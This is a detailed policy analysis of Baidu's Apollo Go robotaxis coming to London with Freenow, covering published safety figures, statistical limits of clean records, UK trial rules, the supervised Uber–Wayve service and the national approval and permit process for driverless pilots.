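That defence would not work as well in London. In Britain a pedestrian who crosses on a red signal usually commits no offence, and people do it constantly. Baidu's safety statements also rely on who was at fault. After the accident in Chongqing, the company said its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident", presumably meaning one for which Apollo Go was responsible. Such a count leaves out collisions in which the other person was legally to blame, even if a more careful driver would have avoided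 them.

There must be other incidents that attracted less attention than these. The AI Incident Database's page on Baidu lists the stoppage and a collision with a pedestrian, but such databases depend heavily on press reports, which would rarely cover a scraped door or a passenger's sore neck.

### The figures Baidu publishes

Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres under automated control by the end of October 2026, including about 34 million between July and September, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The most recent figure for driverless distance is more than 240 million kilometres, which Baidu (2026) reported in its second-quarter results in August. According to a note to those results, Baidu's operating data come from unaudited internal records.

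The total number of rides passed 20 million in February, as Baidu stated in a stock exchange filing, and 22 million in April. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that it had passed 23 million by August, but this is an automated summary and therefore a weak source. Baidu rounds these totals, but they imply that rides fell from about a million a month to perhaps a quarter or half of that. The loss of Wuhan would explain much of the drop.

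Baidu had also reported the number of driverless rides each quarter. There were 3.4 million in the last three months of 2025 and, according to *Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis hit London streets with Freenow by Lyft* (Juurikas, 2026), 3.2 million in the first three months of 2026. Baidu's results for the second quarter, when the Wuhan fleet was off the road, did not include this figure.

Outsiders most need figures on serious crashes, but Baidu offers only general claims. Apollo Go says on its website that it has driven more than 330 million kilometres "without a single major accident", but does not define "major accident" alongside the claim. A fatal crash would surely count, but it is less clear whether an accident that broke someone's leg or dropped a car into a three-metre pit would.

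Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, went further at a business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, saying that robotaxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers. Gasgoo's account of the speech gives no method for the comparison. Pan had used the same factor of ten in earlier slides, which gave the distance as 170 million kilometres, less than half of today's total. If Baidu had recalculated the ratio as its data grew, it would probably have changed at least a little, so the figure looks more like a slogan than a measurement.

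According to Pan's slides, Apollo Go's rate of insurance claims is also one fourteenth of the rate for human drivers. This may be better evidence, because an insurer has its own reasons to count claims carefully. To interpret it, a reader would need to know whether the rate is per kilometre or per car, which human drivers Baidu used for comparison, and whether the company pays for small repairs without making a claim.

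Apollo Go's *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility* argues more generally that human error causes 94% of road accidents. The figure comes from the American road safety agency, which has warned against reading it as the share of crashes that drivers cause. Even if the figure were right, replacing human drivers would not prevent new mistakes by software, such as stopping on an elevated motorway. The page also overstates non-fatal road injuries, giving a figure of 200 to 500 million a year, ten times the World Health Organization's estimate, which Pan quotes correctly.

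Waymo publishes far more safety data. On its safety page, it compares its crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, and gives 95% confidence intervals to show the statistical uncertainty. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (47 fewer), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (707 fewer). These figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 50, and about 155 injury crashes instead of 860.

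Waymo is still reporting on itself, and its results depend on how it estimates the rate for human drivers. But its researchers have published their methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals, and American rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars to the government. Outsiders can check Waymo's figures against those reports and recalculate the comparison. Nobody can check Li's factor of ten this way. Apollo Go's cars may well be as safe as Waymo's, but Baidu has not published the evidence to show it.

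### What a clean year in London would prove

London will produce its own record, and how much it can establish depends on how many miles the fleet drives. If a fleet averages *r* events per mile and the events are independent, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no event, there is 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

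Under this rule, small demonstrations prove little. After Baidu's 40 demonstration trips in Dubai without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 3/40, or about one intervention every 13 trips. Kumar also reported hundreds of trial rides there with no safety incidents. If there were 500 rides, the true rate could be as high as about one incident every 167 rides, which would be alarming in a taxi service.

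Suppose Freenow has 50 RT6s in London and each drives 150 miles a day. Both figures are fairly generous for a fleet that may number only in the tens. The cars would cover about 2.7 million miles in a year, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives in five days. If no events occurred in that year, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 divided by 2.7 million, or about 1.1 per million miles.

British drivers already do better than that on average. Great Britain had about 1,500 fatal collisions in 2024, and about 100,000 in which someone was injured or killed, over roughly 336 billion vehicle miles, according to the Department for Transport. The table shows how far the 50 cars would have to drive without either kind of collision to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe.

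| Event | British rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal collision | 0.0045 | 670 million | more than 240 years |
| Collision with any injury | 0.3 | 10 million | nearly 4 years |

Even a fleet with the average British injury rate would have about a 45% chance of having no injury collision in the year. One such collision would not prove much either, because it would raise the upper bound from 1.1 to about 1.7 per million miles and might be entirely the other driver's fault.

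The national average is a demanding standard for London because the capital's crowded streets have several times as many injury collisions per mile, perhaps one per million miles. A year without an injury collision would be just about enough to suggest that the RT6s were no worse than the city's average. The official rates also count a collision once even if it involves two cars, so an average car is in more collisions than the table implies. Allowing for that could nearly halve the distances needed. But the police never hear about many minor injuries, while a robotaxi's cameras and sensors record almost everything that touches it.

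As long as a safety driver is on board, a clean record also depends on the driver's skill. The number of interventions is therefore more informative than the number of crashes for the present trial. Interventions will be much more common than crashes, and engineers can learn from each one what the software would have done by itself.

Evidence from China could fill part of the gap, because the distances there are much greater. If Apollo Go had no fatal crash in its 240 million driverless kilometres (about 149 million miles), that would show only that its fatal crash rate is below about 0.02 per million miles, a limit more than four times the British average. Average British drivers would have had a roughly even chance of covering the same distance without a fatal collision. So even if Baidu's favourite claim is true, it cannot show that the cars are as safe as British drivers in terms of deaths,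 let alone ten times safer.

Injury collisions are common enough to test Li's claim. At the British rate, 149 million miles would produce about 45 of them, and a fleet ten times safer would have four or five, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Baidu presumably has the count and could publish it, with a clear definition of injury and a comparison with human drivers on the same Chinese roads. The result would not transfer directly to London, but it would give regulators a reasonable starting estimate, which they could confirm or correct after a few million miles of driving there.

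Testing in Hong Kong has covered too little distance so far to show that Apollo Go's injury collision rate is as low as the British average. Even if Apollo Go had driven all 240,000 kilometres of testing there without an injury, the upper bound on its rate would be about 20 injury collisions per million miles, more than 60 times the British average.

None of these calculations covers a failure like the one in Wuhan. The 3/*n* rule assumes that events are independent, but 100 cars that stop together for one reason count as a single event, however many miles they have driven. A fleet-wide fault might happen only once in several years, so a year without one in London would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Engineers can test for this fault directly by cutting an RT6's connection on a closed track, in traffic and in the middle of a manoeuvre, and checking whether the car gets to the side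 of the road without help.

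## Testing on London roads with a safety driver

Freenow and Baidu did not have to pass a test of that kind, or any official test of the driving software, or get a permit before they took the RT6 onto public roads in Brent. A company may try out automated driving on any road in Britain as long as a person is ready to take over.

### Why the tests needed no permit

British traffic law places most of its duties on the driver. An RT6 with a safety driver legally has a driver even while the software steers, so the ordinary rules can apply. The November 2023 text of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for trials lists three legal conditions. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator must be "ready, able, and willing to resume control". Companies that meet these conditions don't need a permit or a surety bond (money pledged against possible damage).

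The safety driver is responsible for the car whether or not the software is driving. The driver must hold the right class of driving licence and keep to the speed limit, and may not watch films during the journey.

The Code is not law. Connick (2026) called it a "permissive, non-statutory framework" in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles to the London Assembly. Ignoring the Code would therefore not be an offence in itself, but it would make a crash much harder to defend, because a court may consider whether the company followed it. Following the Code does not guarantee immunity from liability.

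The government revised the Code on 24 June 2026, about five weeks before the Brent tests began. The revision was meant to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, according to the update note on the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). It may have changed some details of the 2023 text, but Connick listed the same three conditions the day before.

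The safety driver does not have to sit in the car. The 2023 text allows a driver "in or out of the vehicle", and the UK government uses the same wording when distinguishing trials from driverless pilots in its guidance for the emergency services. A company could run a trial with an empty driver's seat if a remote operator could take control at any moment and the company had satisfied itself that this was as safe as having a driver on board. Apollo Go has used remote driving in Wuhan, so an RT6 seen in Brent next year with nobody in the front might still be on a trial.

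### What companies should do under the Code

Most of the Code is advice about running a trial responsibly. Safety drivers should ideally have several years' experience and a clean driving history. They should know the system's limits, preferably from long practice on closed tracks, and train for handovers between software and human, because a driver who is unsure which of them is steering may react too late. Watching software that rarely makes a mistake is dull, so companies should also limit drivers' hours, monitor their attention and consider putting a second person in the car. Safety drivers should also look where a normal driver would, to avoid distracting other road users.

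Before starting, a company should write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the trial is free from unreasonable risk. For Brent, it would cover the cars, the streets and conditions, the training of the safety drivers and who is responsible for what. The software should already have been tested in simulation and on closed tracks. Since no permit depends on the safety case, the company decides for itself whether the argument is sound. The Code recommends publishing a shortened version, which would at least let outsiders look for gaps.

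The recommendations on data are more exact. At least ten times a second, a recorder in the car should log its speed, position, steering and braking, the software version, nearby road users and every intervention by the safety driver. At 20 miles per hour, that is at least one record every 90 centimetres. The rate should rise to 50 times a second from 30 seconds before an incident to 15 seconds after it. Police should be able to get the data quickly and read it without specialist analysis. The record must at least show who or what was controlling the car.

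Companies should also tell the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles about a trial in advance, and talk to the police, the emergency services and the authorities responsible for the roads. In Brent, Transport for London is responsible for the main routes and the borough council for most other streets. Transport for London (2025) encourages companies to tell it about their trials and to follow its guidance. A council that considers a trial unsuitable can propose an alternative, but the Code gives it no veto.

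### The tests in Brent

The RT6s in Brent have been collecting data and adapting to London's streets since 28 July, according to *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing* (Salisbury, 2026). Lyft described Brent as the area "to start with", so the tests may spread to other boroughs.

Members of the public do not appear to be riding in the cars. The Irish Times likened the tests to Waymo's in London, which carry no passengers. According to Lyft's press release, public rides will start in 2027. Employees may be riding along, but the companies have not said so.

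The number of cars is still uncertain. Dent reported dozens of RT6s at the start, but *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) put the total on test runs around London in mid-October at a couple of dozen. That total would have to include Waymo's and Wayve's cars, and the Apollo Go cars that Uber is testing separately. Wolmar gives no source for his figure, but it is a reason to doubt that Freenow's fleet is large.

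Freenow and Baidu have not published:

- the number of cars, or how far they have driven
- the hours, weather and types of street in which they drive
- the number of takeovers by safety drivers, or of collisions
- a safety case, even in shortened form.

The companies do not have to publish any of this, and their silence is not evidence that the tests are going badly. But without the information, outsiders cannot tell whether an RT6 in Brent typically drives itself for two minutes or two hours at a time. The July release does not mention talks with Brent Council or the police, though the companies may well have contacted both.

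techUK, the technology industry's trade body, says that companies have tested in London under the Code since 2017 "without serious incident". It does not define a serious incident or give a mileage, and its members want to sell these services. Even so, a bad crash would probably have made the news, so the claim is plausible. It is better evidence about the safety drivers, however, than about the software.

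### What takeovers measure

A takeover happens when the safety driver starts steering or braking, by choice or because the system prompts them to. Companies usually calculate the miles driven per takeover. For years, California required companies testing there to report their takeovers, and newspapers used these figures to rank the companies.

The number of takeovers depends on the safety driver as well as the software. Suppose that, per thousand miles, the software makes *d* dangerous errors, all of which the driver catches, and the driver also takes over *u* times when the software would have driven safely. The company records *d* + *u* takeovers, but only *d* shows how often the car would be in danger without a driver.

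| Invented example, per 1,000 miles | Dangerous errors (*d*) | Unneeded takeovers (*u*) | Takeovers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a nervous safety driver | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Car with a relaxed safety driver | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The second car has half as many takeovers but makes three times as many dangerous errors. In practice, a safety driver will also miss some errors, such as when the car passes a cyclist too closely without consequence, and these are not counted.

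A company can also increase its miles per takeover by choosing easier streets, such as driving repeatedly along a quiet road in Brent instead of a high street. If managers or regulators treat the number of takeovers as a target, safety drivers may feel pressure to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the trial more dangerous.

Monthly changes in takeovers are hard to interpret even when the figures are reported honestly. If a fleet has 40 takeovers in one month and 30 in the next over the same distance, the drop of 10 is only weak evidence that the software improved, because the difference between two such months varies by about 8 from chance alone (the square root of 40 + 30). Baidu will presumably also have updated the software in the meantime, so the older miles were driven by a version no longer in use.

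Engineers can learn more from a takeover by replaying it. They load the recorded scene into a simulator, let the software continue from the moment the human stepped in, and check whether the car would have hit anything. This separates *d* from *u* only roughly, because simulated drivers and pedestrians may not react as the real ones would have. Engineers can also run the software in the background while the safety driver drives, and compare its plan with what the human did. If the Brent cars follow the Code, Baidu has the recordings it needs for replays. A list of takeovers sorted by cause and replayed outcome would be far more useful to the public than an average alone.

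### Cars that got stuck

In some failures in London, the cars simply stopped. Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, told The New York Times in early September that he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge about two weeks earlier. According to his account, which The Irish Times carried, two autonomous vehicles had come face to face on a one-lane road and were stuck until the safety drivers took over.

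This account comes from one witness, who joined the jam after it had begun and may not have seen how it started. He also has a professional interest in the subject, though he said he was not too worried about his job. He did not say whose cars they were, but they were probably not Freenow's, because Tower Bridge is several miles outside Brent.

The story is still believable, because it describes the hardest version of the narrow-street problem. Without a human to creep forward first, two robotaxis may each wait for the other to move, especially if both run the same software and apply the same rule. A takeover count would include the jam as two events, neither of them dangerous. Without safety drivers, though, both cars would have needed remote assistance while traffic built up behind them.

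Wolmar, a self-described long-time sceptic of driverless cars, saw something similar. He overtook a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because its software could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. If the safety driver just waited, the stop would not have counted as a takeover. The London Assembly's Transport Committee also heard of hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres, and its chair, Caroline Russell, wrote that they raised concerns about congestion as well as road danger. None of the cars in these accounts was identified as an RT6, and a few anecdotes cannot show how common such stoppages are. To show that, companies would have to publish how often and for how long their cars hold up other traffic.

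### The first supervised passenger service

Uber and Wayve moved beyond testing on 3 September 2026, when they began carrying paying passengers in London with a safety driver in every car. Uber owns and operates the electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and Wayve supplies the driving software, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*.

A month earlier, Transport for London had approved a one-year trial of up to 15 cars and licensed them as private hire vehicles. The operator, driver and vehicle on a private hire trip must all hold licences from the same authority, a rule Autonomous Vehicle International calls a "triple-lock". Uber already had an operator's licence and could find licensed drivers. Licensing the cars was new, because Wayve had modified them.

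Transport for London said that experts had assessed the modifications, including six cameras, and found that they "do not compromise passenger safety", according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026). This finding concerns the equipment. Nobody had to show that the software could drive unsupervised, because a licensed private hire driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible for the whole trip. The journeys also take place under the Code, so the service is legally a trial with paying customers.

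Someone who books an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be offered a Mach-E at no extra cost, but cannot request one. They can switch to an ordinary Uber before the car arrives. Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that more than 140,000 people had opted in through the app by the launch. Because there are at most 15 cars, nearly all of these people will wait a long time for a ride. Passengers unlock the car with the app and can follow its planned route on a screen. The service covers London but not its airports, and the app does not show the usual tip request.

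Business Travel News Europe's *Uber and Wayve launch autonomous rides in London* reported that all 15 cars were licensed at the start and that the fleet should "grow thoughtfully over time". Expanding the fleet beyond 15 would need another decision by Transport for London, which has promised to monitor the cars closely and act at once if passengers are at risk.

Two days before the launch, a New York Times reporter took a ride in which the safety driver rested his hands on his lap as the car passed Westminster Abbey and drove through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. This was a single trip, with Wayve's chief executive in the back seat. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, welcomed the service mainly for the evidence it could produce. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, he also repeated a warning that technology tested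 elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London".

### Whether Freenow could do the same

Freenow could take this step before going driverless, as the law does not reserve it for Uber. Transport for London told the BBC's *London's driverless revolution* that private hire licensing is still open to vehicles with "a driver who is responsible for the driving task". Freenow already offers private hire trips in London, so it should easily meet the operator's part of the triple lock. To meet the driver's part, it could train licensed private hire drivers as safety drivers or help its current safety operators get private hire licences.

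The vehicle is the difficult part to assess because Baidu designed the whole RT6 as a robotaxi, and no ordinary version is on British roads for comparison. Ford sells the Mach-E in Britain, so Transport for London could concentrate on what Wayve had added to it. Once the RT6 had met national vehicle rules, inspectors would have to consider everything from its sliding doors to the driver's position.

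Freenow also can't be sure how many cars it would get. TaxiPoint's *London ‘robocab’ cap sparks awkward question* points out that Transport for London has said for years that it has no power to limit the number of private hire vehicles, and asks what the basis is for the cap of 15. The limit may apply to the approval of the modifications. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that Transport for London said on 28 September it had cleared modifications for trials of up to 15 cars. If that is the basis, Transport for London could set a similar limit for the RT6. A cap of 15 would not hurt Freenow much at first, since it expects only tens of vehicles over the next year or two.

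Uber began public rides 29 days after the licences were announced, but Wayve had been training its software on London's roads since 2018. Baidu would be asking for the same trust after months of testing, and Freenow's cars would have done most or all of their testing in one borough. However, Baidu's record of commercial service abroad is much longer than Wayve's commercial record, and a licensed driver would still be in the car to correct mistakes.

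Freenow had not yet applied for a driverless permit as of 15 October, according to Wright's *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (2026). In the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), Russell called the supervised approval "not entirely unexpected" but did not expect Transport for London to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage.

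Supervised rides look considerably more achievable than driverless ones in the first half of 2027. They would also give the RT6 practice it cannot get by driving around Brent without customers, such as finding a legal place to stop when the passenger is waiting across the road.

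## National approval for a car with no driver

Without a safety driver, an RT6 has no driver in the legal sense, and the Code of Practice for trials no longer covers it. A pilot needs several national approvals instead. The Department for Transport published the official instructions in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) on 31 March. Companies have been able to apply since 22 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

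| Step | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early talks | Is the company ready to apply? | Nobody formally, though three government bodies take part |
| Vehicle approval | Does the car meet ordinary technical standards? | Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) for a whole model; usually the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) for a single car |
| Registration | Can the car go on the official record of vehicles? | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) |
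| Vehicle special order | Which rules may the car break, and on what conditions? | VCA, on behalf of the Transport Secretary |
| Listing | Can the car drive itself safely and lawfully? | Transport Secretary |

A service for the public also needs a passenger permit from the DVSA, which can assess the permit application while the VCA works on the order.

### Early talks and the ordinary rules for cars

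The VCA, the DVSA and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles expect long discussions before a company applies. The company describes its car, its driving system, its commercial plans and the organisations involved. The formal application adds the area, the dates, the operational design domain and the arrangements for remote help. Officials may ask for a demonstration drive before they agree to assess the rest. The department sets no deadline for these steps, so an applicant can't work out a launch date from the guidance.

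Several companies can apply together in different roles. Baidu could provide evidence about the car and its software, while Lyft and Freenow could provide evidence about running a fleet.

The car must also pass the checks that apply to any other car. Under type approval, a manufacturer shows that a sample car meets the technical standards and that the factory will build the rest to match. Individual approval covers one car at a time, which is slow for thousands of vehicles but practical for the tens that Freenow expects. A company can skip both by registering a car as a prototype, but only for restricted purposes. The first RT6s in London were awaiting certification in June, and the companies have not said which kind the cars received. The cars' presence in Brent therefore does not show that the model has the approval a commercial service would need.

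The department expects that cars designed only for self-driving, such as those without a driver's seat or manual controls, are "unlikely to be approvable" for now. The technical standards are written for cars with a human driver. They cover matters such as the view from the driver's seat and how hard a foot must press the brake pedal, which can't be tested in a car without one.

This obstacle may shrink. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards amended roughly 90 regulations to also cover vehicles without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Britain applies UN vehicle regulations, but the amendments have to take effect and the VCA has to learn to use them. Until then, the approval rules are another practical reason to keep the RT6's steering wheel.

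### Permission to leave a moving car unattended

Even an RT6 with a steering wheel and full approval would break the law if it drove off empty. Regulation 107 of Britain's 1986 rules on the construction and use of vehicles in substance prohibits leaving a motor vehicle on a road without a licensed driver in attendance, unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. A robotaxi is unattended with its motor running for the whole of every trip. A passenger in the back doesn't obviously solve the problem, because that person may have no licence and can't reach the controls.

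A vehicle special order, made under the Road Traffic Act 1988, lets a vehicle use the roads although it breaks certain rules. The applicant names each rule, explains why the car can't comply, and shows what it will do instead to keep people safe. The department's guidance generally requires vehicle approval as well as the order, although Wong's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance* presents the two as alternatives.

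An order covers particular cars, identified by chassis or registration number, so Freenow could not add another 50 RT6s without going back to the VCA. Certain changes to hardware or software also require advance notice to the agency, which decides case by case which changes count. Baidu will want to update its software often as the cars start driving on new London streets, and strict conditions would slow those updates. Loose conditions could leave the cars running software quite different from the version the VCA assessed.

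The next step is listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Transport Secretary keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so on British roads. The special order helps a car qualify, because a car that broke Regulation 107 whenever it drove itself could hardly meet the condition about lawful use. Once the car is listed, its registered keeper tells the DVLA to record it as self-driving.

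*Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles in May 2026, more than four years after the department first published the page.

The list will also affect advertising. Simmons & Simmons explain that from 7 January 2027, a company marketing an unlisted vehicle to end users in the UK may not call it "driverless", "self-driving" or "autonomous". If passengers count as end users, Freenow could still sell supervised rides in an unlisted RT6 but could not advertise the car as autonomous.

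### As safe as a careful and competent driver

To get the order, Baidu would have to show that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The risk can come from a malfunction, such as a failed camera, or from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as one that drives into a marked pit with every sensor working.

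The phrase "competent and careful" has a longer history than the pilot scheme. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, considered three possible standards in their work on automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

They left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the first standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for the full regime. The department still prefers that standard, arguing that it is higher than the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It rejects anything stricter, partly because nobody has defined a higher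 standard that officials could measure.

That objection also applies to the chosen standard. The department gives no crash rate for careful and competent drivers, and members of the public who discussed the phrase in six government workshops often found it somewhat ambiguous. The department therefore judges how a car behaves instead of counting its crashes. It groups good driving under five headings: control of the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. The DVSA and the VCA have adapted the framework driving examiners use into a behaviour test for automated vehicles, which they intend to use first on applications for special orders.

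Before a launch, the only practical way to assess a driverless car is to examine how it drives, because gathering enough collision data would take too long. Suppose careful drivers have about 0.15 injury collisions per million miles, half the British average. A fleet would need to drive 20 million miles without an injury collision to show with 95% confidence that it meets the same standard, which would take 50 cars in London more than seven years.

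But a driving test can only sample a car's driving. If an examiner watched an RT6 cross 200 mini-roundabouts without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 67. The department also assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, many cars together will be as safe as careful drivers. That may be wrong in the cases that worry people most. Each of the cars that stopped in Wuhan might have passed a driving test that morning, but a hundred careful human drivers would not all have stopped in the road at once.

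For this reason the VCA examines much more than driving. It first looks at how the company works, including its safety management system, which is its routine for finding risks, assigning people to deal with them and checking the results. It then assesses the safety case, including the scenario tests behind it, and finally makes its own spot checks in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The government therefore judges the safety case for a pilot, whereas the companies judge their own in Brent.

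Simulated tests count only if the simulation suits the system under test. Baidu would presumably have to show that its simulated traffic resembles London's, including drivers who flash their headlights in narrow streets. An applicant may propose a different method of assessment if it can explain why the method is equivalent, so Baidu might be able to use some evidence from Hong Kong and China. The department draws on American evidence, mostly from Waymo, when it argues that automated vehicles can meet the standard, but it acknowledges that the findings may not hold for other companies.

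### What the operator has to show

Approval depends on the driving system and on whether the company running it can look after a stranded passenger. Officials read the operator's procedures, then visit the site before launch to see whether staff follow them. The operator must be able to detect faults and passengers in difficulty during a journey, maintain the cars, and keep inspection records for at least 15 months. It also needs protection against cyberattacks and unreliable staff.

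Remote assistance must be "limited to advice only". The scheme also excludes any car that needs a person to monitor it and step in at once for safety, wherever that person sits. Waymo's remote assistance seems to fit these rules, but the remote driving that Smith described in Wuhan does not.

It is less clear whether a remote worker could switch off the automated system and drive a broken-down car to the kerb. The operator's incident plan has to cover moving a car, even a damaged one, in an emergency, but no method is prescribed. Sending someone to sit in the driver's seat is slower but raises fewer legal questions.

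The operator must also give evidence of the delay, capacity and coverage of its mobile connection, and of what happens when it fails. Officials could use this requirement to demand a disconnection test on a moving RT6, and can be expected to do so after Wuhan.

The incident plan must set out how firefighters, police and ambulance crews can get into the car, stop it moving, find the electrical parts and free trapped passengers. It must also cover how those passengers will complete their journeys.

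### Reports within 24 hours and 30 days

Once a pilot begins, the operator must send the government a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious event, and certain reports within 30 days. It also sends regular reports at intervals that officials set for each pilot. The special order defines which events count as serious, and these will include collisions and traffic offences. If the operator misses a report or breaks another condition, the department can revoke the order, and the cars must then stop driving themselves on public roads.

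Five months after the Wuhan stoppage, Baidu had still not explained it. Under a British pilot, these deadlines would almost certainly have required the company to notify officials by the next evening and report more fully within the month.

The public might still not have read the explanation. But the department intends to collect data on safety, traffic flow and the use of remote assistance, and to make information available for public scrutiny. It will ask operators to sign an agreement that may allow it to share data with researchers, local authorities and the public, and operators that break the agreement can also lose the order. Londoners may therefore learn more about a few driverless RT6s than they have about the test cars in Brent.

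### Who pays after a crash

Listing also changes who pays after an accident. If a listed, insured RT6 hits a cyclist in Wembley while driving itself, the 2018 Act requires the car's insurer to compensate the cyclist directly. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but does not have to prove negligence or find the error in Baidu's software. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the compensation falls accordingly. An injured passenger can claim in the same way.

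The insurer can then try to recover its money from whoever was responsible, which might be Baidu for a software fault or the operator for bad maintenance. The main merit of this arrangement is that an insurer has the lawyers and engineers for such a dispute, which most cyclists lack. The guidance requires a policy that covers this liability and states the pilot's purpose and duration.

None of this applies in Brent today, because the 2018 Act's special rule covers only listed vehicles. Anyone hurt by a test car there would normally have to show that the safety driver or a company was at fault.

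The 2018 Act covers compensation but does not establish who commits the offence if an empty car runs a red light. During a pilot, the government can respond through the special order, but revoking it would be a heavy punishment for one red light. The later law is much clearer about who is responsible.

### The full regime and its date

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace listing with authorisation, a formal decision that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. It also requires a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, to be responsible for how the vehicle drives. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, this company, rather than the person at the wheel, is primarily responsible for driving offences while the system is driving. The Act also adds an operator licence for journeys with nobody in charge on board.

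A regulator will monitor vehicles in use and be able to impose penalties short of shutting a service down. Independent investigators will look into incidents, as they already do for aircraft and trains. The Transport Secretary will have to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet each year. The full regime would give Freenow and Baidu continuing legal duties as companies, whereas the pilot is an approval for particular cars.

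The previous government expected the full regime for driverless cars to begin in 2026, but the present one delayed it to 2027, as Moran (2025) reported in *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027*. Ministers have kept to that year since. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits*, gives the second half of 2027. A letter to a parliamentary committee in June 2026 gave late 2027, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

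The department's call for evidence on the wider rules closed in March 2026, and by the end of July it had not published a response. The consultation on safety principles ran until 9 September. Officials still had to consult on the authorisation process, and ministers then had to put the detailed regulations before Parliament. A further delay into 2028 would not be surprising.

The pilot route is therefore the realistic option for a 2027 launch, but it is temporary. Passenger permits granted before the full regime takes effect will probably last 12 to 18 months at most, so one issued in June 2027 would expire by December 2028.

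### The United Nations regulation behind the tests

Many of the VCA's tests come from a new UN regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation was still a draft when the department wrote the guidance in March 2026, and the department warned that the tests might change if the draft did. The UN forum approved the regulation on 24 June, but that approval does not bring it into force.

UN News expected that to take about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 members of the underlying 1958 agreement object, which means at least 13. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so failure is very unlikely.

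Countries in the 1958 agreement, which include Britain but not China, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. China backed identical rules under a separate 1998 agreement, but that agreement has no mutual recognition, so a Chinese certificate for the RT6 would not be valid in London. Baidu and its manufacturer could instead apply to an authority in a country that belongs to the 1958 agreement. Under the full British regime, however, that approval would cover only the technical side, and the car would still need authorisation.

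### No driverless approval so far

No company is publicly known to have received approval for a driverless pilot in Britain. Popa reported that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process by 4 September 2026, more than three months after applications opened.

Some companies may have applied. In late July techUK referred to pilot applications "now under consideration", without naming the applicants. Its members include companies that want to run these services, so it was in a position to know. But it described the applications as awaiting Transport for London's approval, so it is unclear how far the national agencies had got in reviewing them. Freenow had not applied for a driverless permit by mid-October.

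Waymo has been the most open about its planned dates, but it has missed them. In January it planned to start a pilot in April and open a driverless service to the public as early as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). The government was not yet accepting applications in April, and September passed without a driverless service.

On 6 November the DVSA refused to confirm whether it held an application from Waymo, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. The site assumes that Waymo will get its listing and permit in the first three quarters of 2027, then spend months on unpaid rides before charging the public. Nobody has completed this process, so the timeline is a guess. If it is roughly right, Freenow and Baidu would have to get from application to paid service faster than Waymo to launch driverless rides in 2027.

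## The passenger permit and Transport for London's consent

National approval would let an RT6 drive itself around London, but Freenow would also need an automated passenger services (APS) permit to carry passengers in it. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants these permits on behalf of the Transport Secretary. For a taxi-like service in London, the DVSA needs the consent of Transport for London, which can therefore block a service even if its cars have national approval.

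According to Connick, companies have been able to apply for a permit since 15 May 2026, when the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations took effect. Simmons & Simmons says the pilot scheme as a whole opened a week later.

### What the permit allows

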